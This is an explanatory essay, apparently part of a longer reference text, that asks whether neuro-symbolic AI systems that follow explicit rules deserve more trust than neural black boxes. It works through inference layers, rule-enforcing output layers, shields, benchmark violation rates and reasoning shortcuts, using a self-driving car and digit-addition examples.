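# Does following symbolic rules make an AI system more trustworthy than a neural black box?

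## The claim and the systems it compares

Artificial intelligence has two long-standing traditions. In symbolic AI, people write knowledge as explicit statements and rules, and a program uses logic to derive conclusions from them. In the neural tradition, a network of simple numerical units learns from examples. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs match the right answers. Nobody can readily tell from those numbers why an input led to a particular output, so people call such a network a black box.

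Many researchers argue that an AI system that reasons with explicit rules deserves more trust than a neural black box. The idea is appealing because a person can look up the rule that produced an answer. But very different systems count as following rules, and people mean several things by trust, so both terms need to be defined before anyone can test the claim.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind is the hand-written rule system. CYC, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s, is a large-scale attempt at one. Experts write common-sense knowledge into it as logical statements, and the program reasons from them. A classical system of this type learns nothing from data. All its conclusions follow from statements that people entered, so a patient person can trace each conclusion back to them.

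A neural black box, by contrast, computes its output using numbers that no one wrote or gave a meaning. The image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012 uses some 60 million of these numbers to assign a photograph one of a thousand labels based on its pixels.

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. The most relevant kind here is the neuro-symbolic predictor, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines as a model that infers its answer by reasoning over concepts, which are named, human-readable properties of the input. One such predictor, DeepProbLog, can learn to add handwritten digits. It receives two pictures, say of a 3 and a 5, and a neural network called the concept extractor estimates which digit each picture shows. The domain rules,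 which the literature abbreviates as K, consist of one equation: the answer is the first digit plus the second. An inference layer applies this rule by computing the probability of each possible sum. For 8, it adds up the probabilities of all nine pairs of digits that make 8. It then returns the most probable sum. The training examples normally give only the correct sum, without labels for the individual digits.

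In the last kind of system, a language model works with a solver, a program that computes what follows from a set of logical formulas. In Logic-LM, a system from 2023, the language model translates a question from ordinary English into logic, a step known as formalisation, and the solver computes the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is similar but replaces the solver with a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid.

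These kinds of system have no sharp boundaries between them. Commercial language models now routinely call calculators, search tools and code interpreters. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) leave open whether adding a Python interpreter makes a system neuro-symbolic in the same way as adding a logic solver does.

### The car at the crossing

Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which is simple enough to illustrate most of the later arguments. The car's only input is a camera image, and it must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present. In logical notation, the rule is pedestrian ∨ red ⇒ stop.

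A hand-written rule system can apply this rule perfectly once it has the fact of whether a pedestrian is there, but getting that fact from raw pixels is the hard part. Belle and Marcus, who favour symbolic methods, think a purely expert-driven approach is unlikely to cope with such data unless neural networks do the data-heavy work. A black box maps the image directly to "stop" or "go" without applying the rule. A language model could translate the written traffic code and a description of the scene into logic, and a solver would then deduce what the car has to do.

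In the neuro-symbolic version, a network estimates the probability of each concept from the image, and the inference layer applies the rule to those probabilities. Suppose the network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.7 and a red light a probability of 0.1. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the probability that the rule requires the car to stop is 0.73.

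Rule compliance, also called validity, means that the output is consistent with the domain rules given the concepts the system predicted. An output can therefore comply even when those concepts are wrong. If the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat and detects no red light, "go" complies with the rule even though the car hits the pedestrian. The rule also doesn't specify when the car should move, so a car that never leaves its parking space complies with it.

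### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify relying on it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI coding agents. People may rely on a bad system because it sounds confident, or refuse a good one because they cannot see how it works. They may also use a system they distrust because they feel they have no alternative, as *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) points out. A survey showing that users like a rule-based system is therefore evidence about trust, but only indirect evidence about whether the trust is deserved.

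Toreini and colleagues also stress that trust is conditional: one party trusts another to do a particular thing in particular circumstances. The same goes for trustworthiness. A system can be fit to sort post and unfit to drive. For the systems at issue here, five properties do most of the work:

- Accuracy: how often the output is right. For the car, this means stopping when it should and also driving when it may.
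- Rule compliance, in the sense just given.
- Robustness: whether the system keeps working when conditions differ from those in training, such as snow, or a pedestrian in a carnival costume.
- Faithful explanation. If the car reports that it stopped for a red light, then the detection of a red light must actually have produced the stop. A plausible story that the system composes afterwards does not count.
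- Ease of correction: whether a person who finds a fault can fix it without retraining everything and without breaking something else.

A system can gain on one of these and lose on another. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, which guarantees that the proofs it delivers are correct but cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate step, because that choice happens inside the neural network. Rules can also reduce accuracy. According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), incorrect or overly restrictive constraints may degrade performance.

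How much each property matters depends on the use. Aleti and colleagues hold that no single dimension is both necessary and sufficient for trustworthiness, and that reliance depends on a combination of them. A hospital that must justify each diagnosis to a patient will give faithful explanation a lot of weight, while a post office sorting letters will mostly care about the error rate.

### The argument in steps

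Advocates rarely set their argument out premise by premise. Put together from what they write, it runs like this:

1. Binding. The domain rules limit which outputs the system can give.
2. Inspection. A person can read the concepts that the system extracted and the steps that led from them to the output.
3. Repair. When an output is wrong, a person can find the faulty concept or rule and correct it.
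4. Conclusion. People therefore have better grounds for relying on such a system than on a neural black box.

Penn State's November 2026 announcement, *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, contains the whole claim in everyday language. A team funded by the US Department of Energy is building a system to inspect welds. A neural network looks for defects such as porosity (small gas holes in the metal). A knowledge graph, which stores expert knowledge as a web of linked facts, connects porosity to possible causes, such as moving the electrode too fast. The system is meant to name the likely cause and suggest a new setting for the welder to check. Engineers will be able to override it and add rules as they learn them. The project is at an early stage, so it shows what engineers hope to get from rules but not yet how well the rules work. Its design also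 leaves a gap in the binding premise, because the rules govern only the diagnosis. The network detects the defects, and if it misses a crack, the rules have nothing to work on.

Each premise has its critics. The most basic objection to the premise that rules bind a system is that many systems only encourage compliance. Their designers penalise rule-breaking outputs during training, but Marra and colleagues note that such penalties permit trade-offs and do not guarantee compliance on future inputs. Where a system does enforce its rules, the rules may be wrong, incomplete or out of date. When a language model works with a solver, the rules apply to the formalised question, which may differ from the one the person asked.

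A more troubling objection to the inspection premise is that a network can learn to attach a concept's name to the wrong things and still produce correct, rule-compliant answers. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. When it happens, a person who reads "red light" in the trace cannot be sure that the network detected a red light. Even without a shortcut, the trace explains only part of the system. In the view of Marra and colleagues, such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. Readers may also misjudge a completely faithful explanation.

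Repair depends on inspection because people have to find a fault before they can fix it. It also requires people who know the correct value of a concept and have time to supply it.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because it is a comparison. Suppose the rule-following car misses one pedestrian in a thousand and a black-box car misses one in a million. The rule-following car's mistakes are much easier to explain afterwards, but hardly anyone would trust it more. The conclusion also assumes that any loss of accuracy is small enough for the other gains to outweigh it. Testing that assumption requires measuring both kinds of system on the same task.

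### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The hope of joining logic and neural networks is decades old, but the wish for trustworthy AI made it more urgent around 2020. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) reviewed twenty years of research and endorsed the strong claim that a semantically sound, explainable and "ultimately trustworthy" system needs a sound reasoning layer in combination with deep learning. They were more careful about explanation, granting that a large knowledge base may be no easier to understand as a whole than a large neural network. They saw its advantage in single cases, where it offers a proof history that shows why a particular outcome came about.

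Three years later, Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) went further in *Neurosymbolic AI*, writing that symbolic knowledge can impose safety constraints and leave audit trails, and so lead to "more trustworthy and dependable AI systems", above all where safety is at stake. They also reported 70% expert satisfaction with a system for mental-health assistance, against 47% for a pipeline built around an older OpenAI language model. These figures give the general claim little support. Satisfaction is closer to trust than to trustworthiness, and the comparison included no pure black box, because the pipeline belonged to a class of language models with symbolic tools that Sheth and colleagues themselves count as neuro-symbolic. Their ratings of neuro-symbolic designs also vary a lot; those that compress symbolic knowledge into a network's numbers get a low grade for explainability to users, because the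 knowledge is no longer explicit.

Belle and Marcus represent the current advocates of neuro-symbolic AI. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised purely neural AI for decades. They argue that, among other faults, it needs vast amounts of data, is opaque, performs poorly when conditions drift away from the training data, and can produce outputs that violate constraints. They call neuro-symbolic methods the most promising path, and probably a necessary one, to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. In the same paper, they say these methods are neither sufficient nor "a magic solution for trustworthiness", and they concede that networks sometimes learn properties other than the intended ones.

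The broadest statement comes from an article that seventeen participants, including d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, wrote after a November 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In it, Chiatti and colleagues describe neuro-symbolic techniques as "of crucial importance" to reliable and ultimately trustworthy systems. They place AI systems on four scales: how explicit the reasoning is, how strong the assurances are, how well people and the system can exchange information, and how the system learns. The scale for assurances runs from networks that need outside checking to systems whose design makes a violation impossible. This is a real advance on treating trustworthiness as a single property. But the article stretches the word "neurosymbolic" to cover the Go program AlphaGo, the protein-folding system AlphaFold and networks with physical symmetries in their architecture. The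 successes of these systems show that built-in structure helps, but they lend little support to the inspection premise, since AlphaGo, as Chiatti and colleagues note, cannot explain why a move is promising.

Doubts about neuro-symbolic AI come largely from researchers in the field. Antonio Vergari, for instance, co-wrote the Dagstuhl article and the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues, who concluded that reasoning shortcuts cast doubt on the trustworthiness and interpretability of existing neuro-symbolic systems.

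### The case for the black box

Defenders of neural models can point out that these models became far more reliable as developers trained them with more data and computing power. They improved first on language and images, then on tasks that require long chains of reasoning. Belle and Marcus support their doubts about language models with tests of planning from 2022 and of algorithmic reasoning from 2025, but models have improved so much since then that these results no longer describe the best of them. A long and varied record of correct outputs can be grounds for relying on a model, as can understanding its mechanism. Marra and colleagues, who advocate symbolic methods, accept that explanations may be optional where people already have sufficient trust in a model.

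Progress on the neuro-symbolic side is harder to judge. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, screened 172 papers published between 2017 and 2024 at leading language and vision conferences. Though sympathetic to the approach, they found that researchers tend to test new methods on artificial data and toy tasks that suit the method, and they considered such tests unfit for comparisons.

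Older rule systems stalled because most of what people know about the world has never been written down, and much of it holds only most of the time. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) want to build cooperation between people and machines on shared symbols, but in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* they acknowledge that symbolic AI is brittle when information is incomplete and computationally intractable in open-ended settings. Delvecchio and colleagues also say that the difficulty of capturing complex domains in fixed rules is an obstacle to practical use. The rule about pedestrians and red lights, for example, does not cover a police officer who waves the car through a red light, a child's ball that rolls into the road with no child yet in sight, or a set of traffic lights lying on the back of a lorry. An engineer can add a rule for each of these, but more exceptions will turn up.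 A network trained on millions of hours of driving may handle many such scenes even though nobody listed them.

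## How rules are built into a neural system, and what they guarantee

The binding premise is that the domain rules limit which outputs a system can give. Whether they do depends on where engineers put them. Some systems apply the rules every time they answer, while others use them only during training and run without them afterward.

### From the image to the decision

For the car at the crossing, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, take an image for which the concept extractor returns 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. They also make the rule run in both directions: the car stops if a pedestrian or a red light is present, and goes if neither is. The inference layer of a probabilistic predictor such as DeepProbLog then computes the probability of each output with this formula:

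p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) × Σ_c 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] × p(c | x)

- x is the input, here the image, and y is a possible output, "stop" or "go".
- c is one complete combination of concept values, such as "red light present, pedestrian absent". The sign Σ_c means that the layer adds up the terms for all such combinations.
- K stands for the domain rules, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The bracket 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] equals 1 if the combination and the output together satisfy the rules, and 0 if they do not.
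- p(c | x) is the probability that the extractor gives to the combination.
- Z is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1.

Two concepts allow four combinations. If the concepts are independent, the extractor assigns probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to "both present", 0.72 to "red light only", 0.02 to "pedestrian only" and 0.08 to "neither". The first three are consistent with "stop", and their probabilities sum to 0.92. "Go" gets the remaining 0.08. Each combination permits exactly one output, so Z is 1.

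Without the second direction of the rule, K would specify only when the car must stop. "Stop" would then be consistent with all four combinations and "go" with only one, so "stop" would get at least half the probability for every image. A car that takes the more probable action would practically never move.

Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in the dark coat and gives both concepts a probability of 0.01. The probability of "go" is then 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and the car complies with the rule as it drives on. The inference layer has passed on the extractor's misplaced confidence, so anyone who reads the 0.98 as a measure of safety will be misled.

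Training uses the same formula. The examples usually contain only the correct output, and training adjusts the extractor to make that output more probable. Suppose an image is labeled "stop", and the extractor returns 0.1 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The formula then gives "stop" a probability of 0.28. Raising either concept's probability would increase that figure, and the label does not indicate which one to raise, so the network can learn to attach a concept's name to the wrong thing.

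The sum also grows fast. With 20 yes-or-no concepts there are about a million combinations, and with 41 there are about 2.2 trillion.

### Four designs

DeepProbLog avoids listing every combination by compiling the rules into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. For the crossing, the circuit is little more than 1 − (1 − red) × (1 − pedestrian). For other rules it can become enormous, and in the worst case no known method avoids the exponential growth. When Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, trained DeepProbLog to add handwritten digits, it could handle sums of two digits, but sums of sixteen exceeded their limit of five seconds per training example. In return, DeepProbLog applies the rules whenever someone uses it, and a combination that contradicts an output adds nothing to that output's probability.

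The Semantic Loss turns the rules into a penalty during training. The network predicts both the concepts and the output, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the concept combinations that fit the correct output. For an image labeled "stop", concept probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. The missed pedestrian, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.01, gives about 3.9. Developers choose a weight for this penalty and add it to the ordinary training error. Computing it takes the same kind of circuit as DeepProbLog, but they can discard the circuit after training, so the finished network is as fast as any other. However, the network isn't guaranteed to follow the rules, because even a penalty of exactly zero on the training data might not carry over to new images, as Marconato and colleagues explain.

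Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the usual version, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "a or b" becomes a + b − a × b. For the crossing this gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same number as before, but in other cases the results differ. "Red and red" means the same as "red", yet its degree of truth is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two ways of writing the same rule can therefore train the network differently. The method needs less computation because it does not sum over combinations, but training gets stuck in poor solutions more easily. After training, the system picks the most probable combination of concepts and then the output that best satisfies the rules. This normally enforces the rules, but if the predicted concepts already break them, as when a traffic light is predicted to be both red and green, no output can satisfy them.

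Abductive learning works backwards from the answer. Suppose the label is "stop" and the network has found neither hazard. The system searches for the combination of concepts closest to the network's prediction that would justify stopping, then trains the network on it as if a person had supplied it. Here "red light only" and "pedestrian only" each change one concept, so the choice depends on how the designers measure distance. The search takes time for every example, and this method too can settle on a poor solution, but the designers can use any reasoning program because training doesn't need to send gradients through it. In use, the system enforces the rules by applying them to the concepts it predicts.

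All four designs agree when the extractor is certain, but they can disagree when it is not, even with the same rule and the same extractor. Suppose the red light and the pedestrian each have a probability of 0.4. DeepProbLog computes a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 for "stop", so the car stops. A Logic Tensor Network or an abductive system first picks the most probable combination, which is "neither" at 0.36, so the car drives on. DeepProbLog's choice seems wiser, but if the car's display shows only the most probable combination, the passenger sees the car stop while the display shows neither a red light nor a pedestrian. The formula keeps outputs consistent with each combination it sums over, but a display that shows only one combination can lose that consistency.

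### Counting violations

Most experiments that count rule violations use a simpler setup, in which the network predicts many outputs at once and the rules define which outputs can occur together. These experiments leave out the step from concepts to a decision, but they test whether networks learn rules from examples and what happens when engineers impose the rules.

The best-known driving test is *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). It uses 22 street videos of about eight minutes each, in which every road user and traffic light has a box around it with some of 41 labels, such as "cyclist", "turn left" or "pavement". Every labelled box in the data obeys all 243 of its rules. Most of the rules forbid a pair of labels from appearing together, such as red and green on the same traffic light. The rules leave out traffic law, such as the duty to cross at crossings, because people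 break it. Of the 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels, the rules permit about five million.

Six video networks, all strong for their time, each broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, and all six sometimes reported a light that was both red and green. The 90% figure overstates how often the predictions were contradictory, because two of the rules require certain labels to be present. A prediction with no labels breaks both, so many violations may be omissions. Higher accuracy did not always mean fewer violations, since one of the more accurate networks broke more rules than a less accurate one.

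Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried both remedies. A fuzzy-logic penalty during training often improved accuracy a little but never significantly reduced the number of rule-breaking predictions. Correcting the outputs afterwards removed every violation. A solver did this in about a thousandth of a second, finding the label changes that satisfied all the rules while minimising a chosen measure of change. The choice of measure affected accuracy. Changing as few labels as possible made all six networks less accurate, but favouring changes to labels the network was usually bad at did not. The best system combined penalty and correction. It raised compliance from under 10% to 100%, but its score on a standard measure of how well it detected what was on the road rose only from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100.

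Later designs build the correction into the network's last layer. *CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues) did this for any rules in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and reported better results than earlier models across 19 datasets. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer that multiplies the probability of each forbidden set of outputs by zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a rule says a light cannot be both red and green, but a network gives "red" 0.6 and "green" 0.55. If it reports every label above 0.5, it reports both. Treated as independent, the two labels give 0.33 to "both", 0.27 to "red only", 0.22 to "green only" and 0.18 to "neither". After the layer removes "both" and rescales the rest, "red only" leads with about 0.40. The actual layer can also represent outputs that depend on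 each other, which makes it more accurate than this calculation suggests.

Konathala and colleagues designed a layer, CASPER, to provide a guarantee that also works on large problems. It goes through the outputs in a fixed order and gives each one the most probable value that the rules allow, given the earlier choices. A preparatory step identifies early choices that would leave a later output with no legal value. The computation for that step grows exponentially with the number of outputs that constrain one another, so CASPER is fast only where the rules are loosely connected.

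The table gives the percentage of each system's outputs that were valid and the percentage that were also correct. In the path tasks, the network must find the route across a grid with the lowest total weight. The larger grids come from maps of the computer game Warcraft II. In the ranking task, the network must predict how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from how that person ranked six others.

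| Task | Plain network | With Semantic Loss | With enforcing layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 4 × 4 (Ahmed and colleagues) | 7.0 / 5.6 | 75.2 / 28.5 | 100 / 37.6 |
| Sushi ranking (Ahmed and colleagues) | 2.7 / 1.0 | 69.8 / 15.0 | 100 / 20.8 |
| Path, 12 × 12 (Ahmed and colleagues) | 56.9 / 55.0 | 61.2 / 59.4 | 100 / 78.2 |
| Path, 12 × 12 (Konathala and colleagues) | 62.5 / 59.7 | not tested | 100 / 78.7 |
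| Path, 30 × 30 (Konathala and colleagues) | 6.4 / 5.1 | not tested | 100 / 12.1 |

The enforcing layer scores best in every row on both measures, so the rules did not reduce accuracy in these tasks. On the largest maps, DeepProbLog, CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer all ran out of time, and CASPER was the only method that always produced a valid path. But seven out of eight of those paths were not optimal. The score counts only optimal paths, so some of the others may have come close.

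The same figures show that enforcement also makes mistakes harder to spot. On the 30 × 30 maps, the plain network rarely produced a valid path, but about four in five of its valid paths were optimal. A user could have discarded the invalid paths and relied on most of the rest. With CASPER, every path is valid but only 12% are optimal, so checking validity no longer helps a user identify the good ones. CASPER is still the better system because it finds more than twice as many optimal paths. Engineers could restore some of the lost warning by recording how often the layer overrides the network's output.

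Konathala and colleagues also tested where the benefit comes from. When they trained a network with CASPER and then removed the layer, only 9.4% of its paths on the 30 × 30 maps were valid, so the network had evidently not learned the rules from training with them. When they added CASPER to a network trained without it, every path was valid and nearly as many were optimal as with the full method.

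A training penalty can achieve much higher compliance than that on some tasks. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) compares a plain network, the Semantic Loss, a semantic probabilistic layer and DeepProbLog on four versions of an artificial task, in which a system must classify two objects and the relation between them. The plain network followed the rules in 1% to 31% of cases. The Semantic Loss raised this to 98% to 100%, far above the 61% to 75% in the table, but hardly increased the share of answers that were entirely right. DeepProbLog followed the rules almost perfectly, but only 2% to 5% of its answers were entirely right, fewer than the plain network's in every version. Some of that gap may be due to translation, since the researchers had to rewrite the rules by hand for DeepProbLog. The semantic probabilistic layer was again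 fully compliant and the most accurate, with 22% to 50% of its answers entirely right.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against neural networks than they appear, because the plain networks in them generally compute each output separately. A network that predicts "red" independently of "green" will naturally produce contradictions. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, tested a network that computes its outputs one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. It was not given the rules, but it learned them well from training examples that all obeyed them. On tasks with two to four rules per output, it broke a rule in 0% to 1.1% of cases, compared with 4% to 10% for a network with separate outputs, and it was more accurate than either of the systems that enforced the rules.

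This is the best evidence in the black box's favour, but the rules were artificial, and a 1.1% violation rate is still too high where a single violation could kill someone. There is also no guarantee that the network will follow the rules on the next input, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding a solver to correct its remaining errors. They also found that accuracy depends on how a system enforces the rules. A CCN+ layer left accuracy almost unchanged or lowered it slightly, while a solver that changed as few outputs as possible raised it by 1.6 to 3.9 points. The same kind of correction did harm in the driving videos. Their software can also use the solver to make the training examples, which may have biased the comparison in the solver's favour.

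Enforcing numerical rules has similarly mixed results. In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) studied networks that generate artificial tables of data, such as patient records in which the highest haemoglobin value must not be below the lowest. In 13 of 25 tests, more than half of the generated records broke a rule, and in five tests all of them did. They added a layer that moves each invalid number to the nearest permitted value, which removed every violation and made the data more useful for training other models. When Buleshnyi and colleagues applied the layer to their own prediction tasks, its outputs were valid but less accurate than those of the plain network.

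### Shields

A car acts many times a second, and each action affects which ones remain safe. A shield is a program that checks every action a learned controller proposes before the machine carries it out. If the rules forbid the action, the shield substitutes a permitted one. The controller can be a black box, because the shield only has to examine what it proposes. (The software package *PiShield* (2024) uses the word more loosely, for output layers like those above.)

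Blocking an action at the moment it becomes dangerous is usually too late. A car that travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 8), or about 14 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian stands 10 metres ahead, no available action is safe. The shield therefore has to intervene while the car can still stop in time, which requires a model of how the car moves. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles to 28 metres, and a shield whose model assumes dry asphalt will let the car get too close to the pedestrian to stop in time.

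The car is therefore guaranteed never to break the rule as long as the shield has the correct position and speed of everything relevant, its model of the car is correct, and it starts from a state in which a safe action exists. Engineers can allow for small measurement errors. If the sensor's distances are off by at most three metres, the shield subtracts three metres from each reading and the guarantee still holds. This correction doesn't work if the sensor misses a pedestrian altogether, because there is no reading to adjust.

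Some shields work with probabilities instead. They multiply the controller's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the controller gives "go" 0.9 and "stop" 0.1, and the concept probabilities are again 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. "Go" is then safe with probability 0.08 and "stop" with probability 1. After rescaling, "go" still has a probability of 0.42, so a car that samples its actions from these probabilities will often run the light. This kind of shield makes dangerous actions rarer but doesn't rule them out. If the network misses the pedestrian and gives both concepts a probability of 0.01, "go" stays at 0.90 and the shield has almost no effect.

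Marconato and colleagues list shielding among the tasks that can reuse a concept extractor trained for something else. This saves work, but the shield then misses whatever the extractor misses. If the controller relies on the same extractor, both fail together on the same pedestrian. Giving the shield a separate sensor, such as radar, makes that less likely, although the guarantee then depends on what that sensor can detect.

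## How correct answers can rest on wrongly understood concepts

Inference layers and shields inherit the extractor's mistakes. Training may not remove these mistakes, because it corrects wrong decisions, and a car can misread the street consistently and still decide correctly every time.

### Many groundings fit the same labels

Suppose the digit adder has only two training examples: pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The intended solution reads every digit as itself. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that a network could also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. It would then compute 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, both correct. Training compares only the sum with the label, so it does not favour the right reading.

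Two more examples would force the network to read all four digits correctly. If 5 + 5 must give 10, the network has to read 5 as 5, and the first of the earlier examples then forces it to read 4 as 4. If 5 + 3 must give 8, it has to read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

More examples don't help the car at the crossing, because the label "stop" is the same whichever hazard an image shows. Suppose engineers photograph every combination of red lights and pedestrians and label each image with the right action. If the extractor reports "red light" for either hazard and never reports "pedestrian", the car still stops in exactly the right images. The same is true if the extractor swaps the two names.

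Wrong groundings like these are called reasoning shortcuts. They differ from the shortcuts machine-learning researchers have long known, in which a network relies on an accident of its training data, such as a watermark that appears mostly on one class of pictures. Better data can expose that kind, but a reasoning shortcut can survive perfect data because the rule itself allows it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that when a network is trained mainly on rules instead of labels, it can also satisfy the rules trivially. For instance, a network that never reports a traffic light satisfies the rule that no light is both red and green.

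The concepts' names make this problem easy to miss. In a hand-written rule system, the person who writes "pedestrian" also supplies the facts about where pedestrians are. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the engineer writes only the name and the rule, and training determines what the name stands for. The underlying difficulty is how to connect a system's symbols to things in the world, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Rules alone cannot make that connection because they only relate symbols to other symbols. Labels connect the output to the world, but when several combinations of concepts lead to the same output, labels don't determine which combination the system learns. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a wrong assignment as "logically indistinguishable from the correct one" when training uses labels alone.

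### Counting the shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues found a way to count the shortcuts in a task. They use four ingredients:

- g is the true combination of concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian only".
- c is the combination that the extractor reports.
- α is the map from true to reported combinations, so α(g) = c. If the extractor reports "red light only" whenever the truth is "pedestrian only", then α(pedestrian only) = red light only. The intended map reports every combination as it is.
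- β is the rule, which assigns an output to each combination. For the crossing, β(pedestrian only) = stop.

A map gives the right output for g if β(α(g)) = β(g). If it does so for every combination in the training data, the network fits the labels perfectly. One of the maps that pass this test is the intended one and all the others are shortcuts, so:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

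The sum runs over all the maps the network can learn, and the bracket again equals 1 when its condition holds. The theorem assumes that the image determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine the correct output. It counts deterministic maps, in which the extractor reports one combination of concepts with certainty for each true combination. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning all have the same deterministic shortcuts, so switching among these designs does not remove them.

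The maps that preserve the labels are easy to count if the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any map. These maps can send each combination to any combination with the same output. If M combinations share an output, each has M possible destinations, so there are M^M ways to map them. The total is the product of these numbers over all outputs.

Exclusive-or, for example, outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The combinations 00 and 11 share the output 0, while 01 and 10 share the output 1. A system can read each combination as either member of its pair without changing the output. This allows 2² = 4 readings per pair, so 4 × 4 = 16 maps preserve every label. One is the intended map, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

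The network has far fewer shortcuts if it must look at each bit separately and read both in the same way. It then has four options: read the bits correctly, flip them, always report 0, or always report 1. The last two fail because they make the output 0 every time. Flipping is the only shortcut left. It works because two bits differ exactly when their flipped versions differ, so a network that learns it always answers correctly even though it misreads every bit.

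At the crossing, three of the four combinations mean "stop" and only "neither" means "go". So 3³ × 1 = 27 maps preserve the labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts. Five of the 26 shuffle the three "stop" combinations, for example by swapping the two concepts' names. Someone who discovered the swap could undo it by renaming the concepts. The other 21 merge at least two of the combinations, so renaming can't recover the lost distinctions.

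The same method gives these counts for other rules:

| Rule, with every combination in the training data | Shortcuts, unrestricted network | Shortcuts, each item read separately |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 15 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of three bits | 65,535 | 0 |
| Stop for a red light or a pedestrian | 26 | 0 |
| Sum of two handwritten digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 0 |

Reading each digit separately works well because each one comes in its own picture. A camera image of a street shows the traffic light and the road together, so the car would need another system to locate each one before it could read them separately.

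Gaps in the data can also bring shortcuts back. One version of the digit task trains on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs and never mixes even digits with odd ones. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) searched this version exhaustively and found 35 shortcuts, even though the network reads each digit separately. Six readings of the even digits and six of the odd digits fit the sums, which gives 36 combinations, one of which is correct. Marconato and colleagues had estimated slightly more shortcuts. In one of the 35, the network reads every digit as the one five places later, wrapping from 9 to 0. It reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3 and 1 + 5 as 6 + 0, and still gets every training sum right.

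The numbers are very large on more realistic tasks. BDD-OIA is a collection of real street images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. For an unrestricted network on this dataset, Marconato and colleagues give a product with about 900 digits.

These figures count possible shortcuts, though, and having more of them does not necessarily make training more likely to find one. Networks also learn some maps more easily than others. A network already trained on a huge number of captioned pictures probably separates pedestrians from traffic lights, so maps that merge the two may be hard for it to learn. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues think such training plausibly helps with elementary concepts like colour and shape, although they cite evidence that these models still fail to identify some basic ones. Even a network that can tell two concepts apart must still attach the right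 name to each, unless the names also come from the earlier training, and training on the task does not penalize it for swapping them.

### When training has to find the right concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that, given unlimited data and the assumptions behind the count, a perfect fit to the labels guarantees correct concepts if two conditions hold. The first is that the task has no deterministic shortcuts. The second, called extremality, concerns extractors that spread their probability over several combinations.

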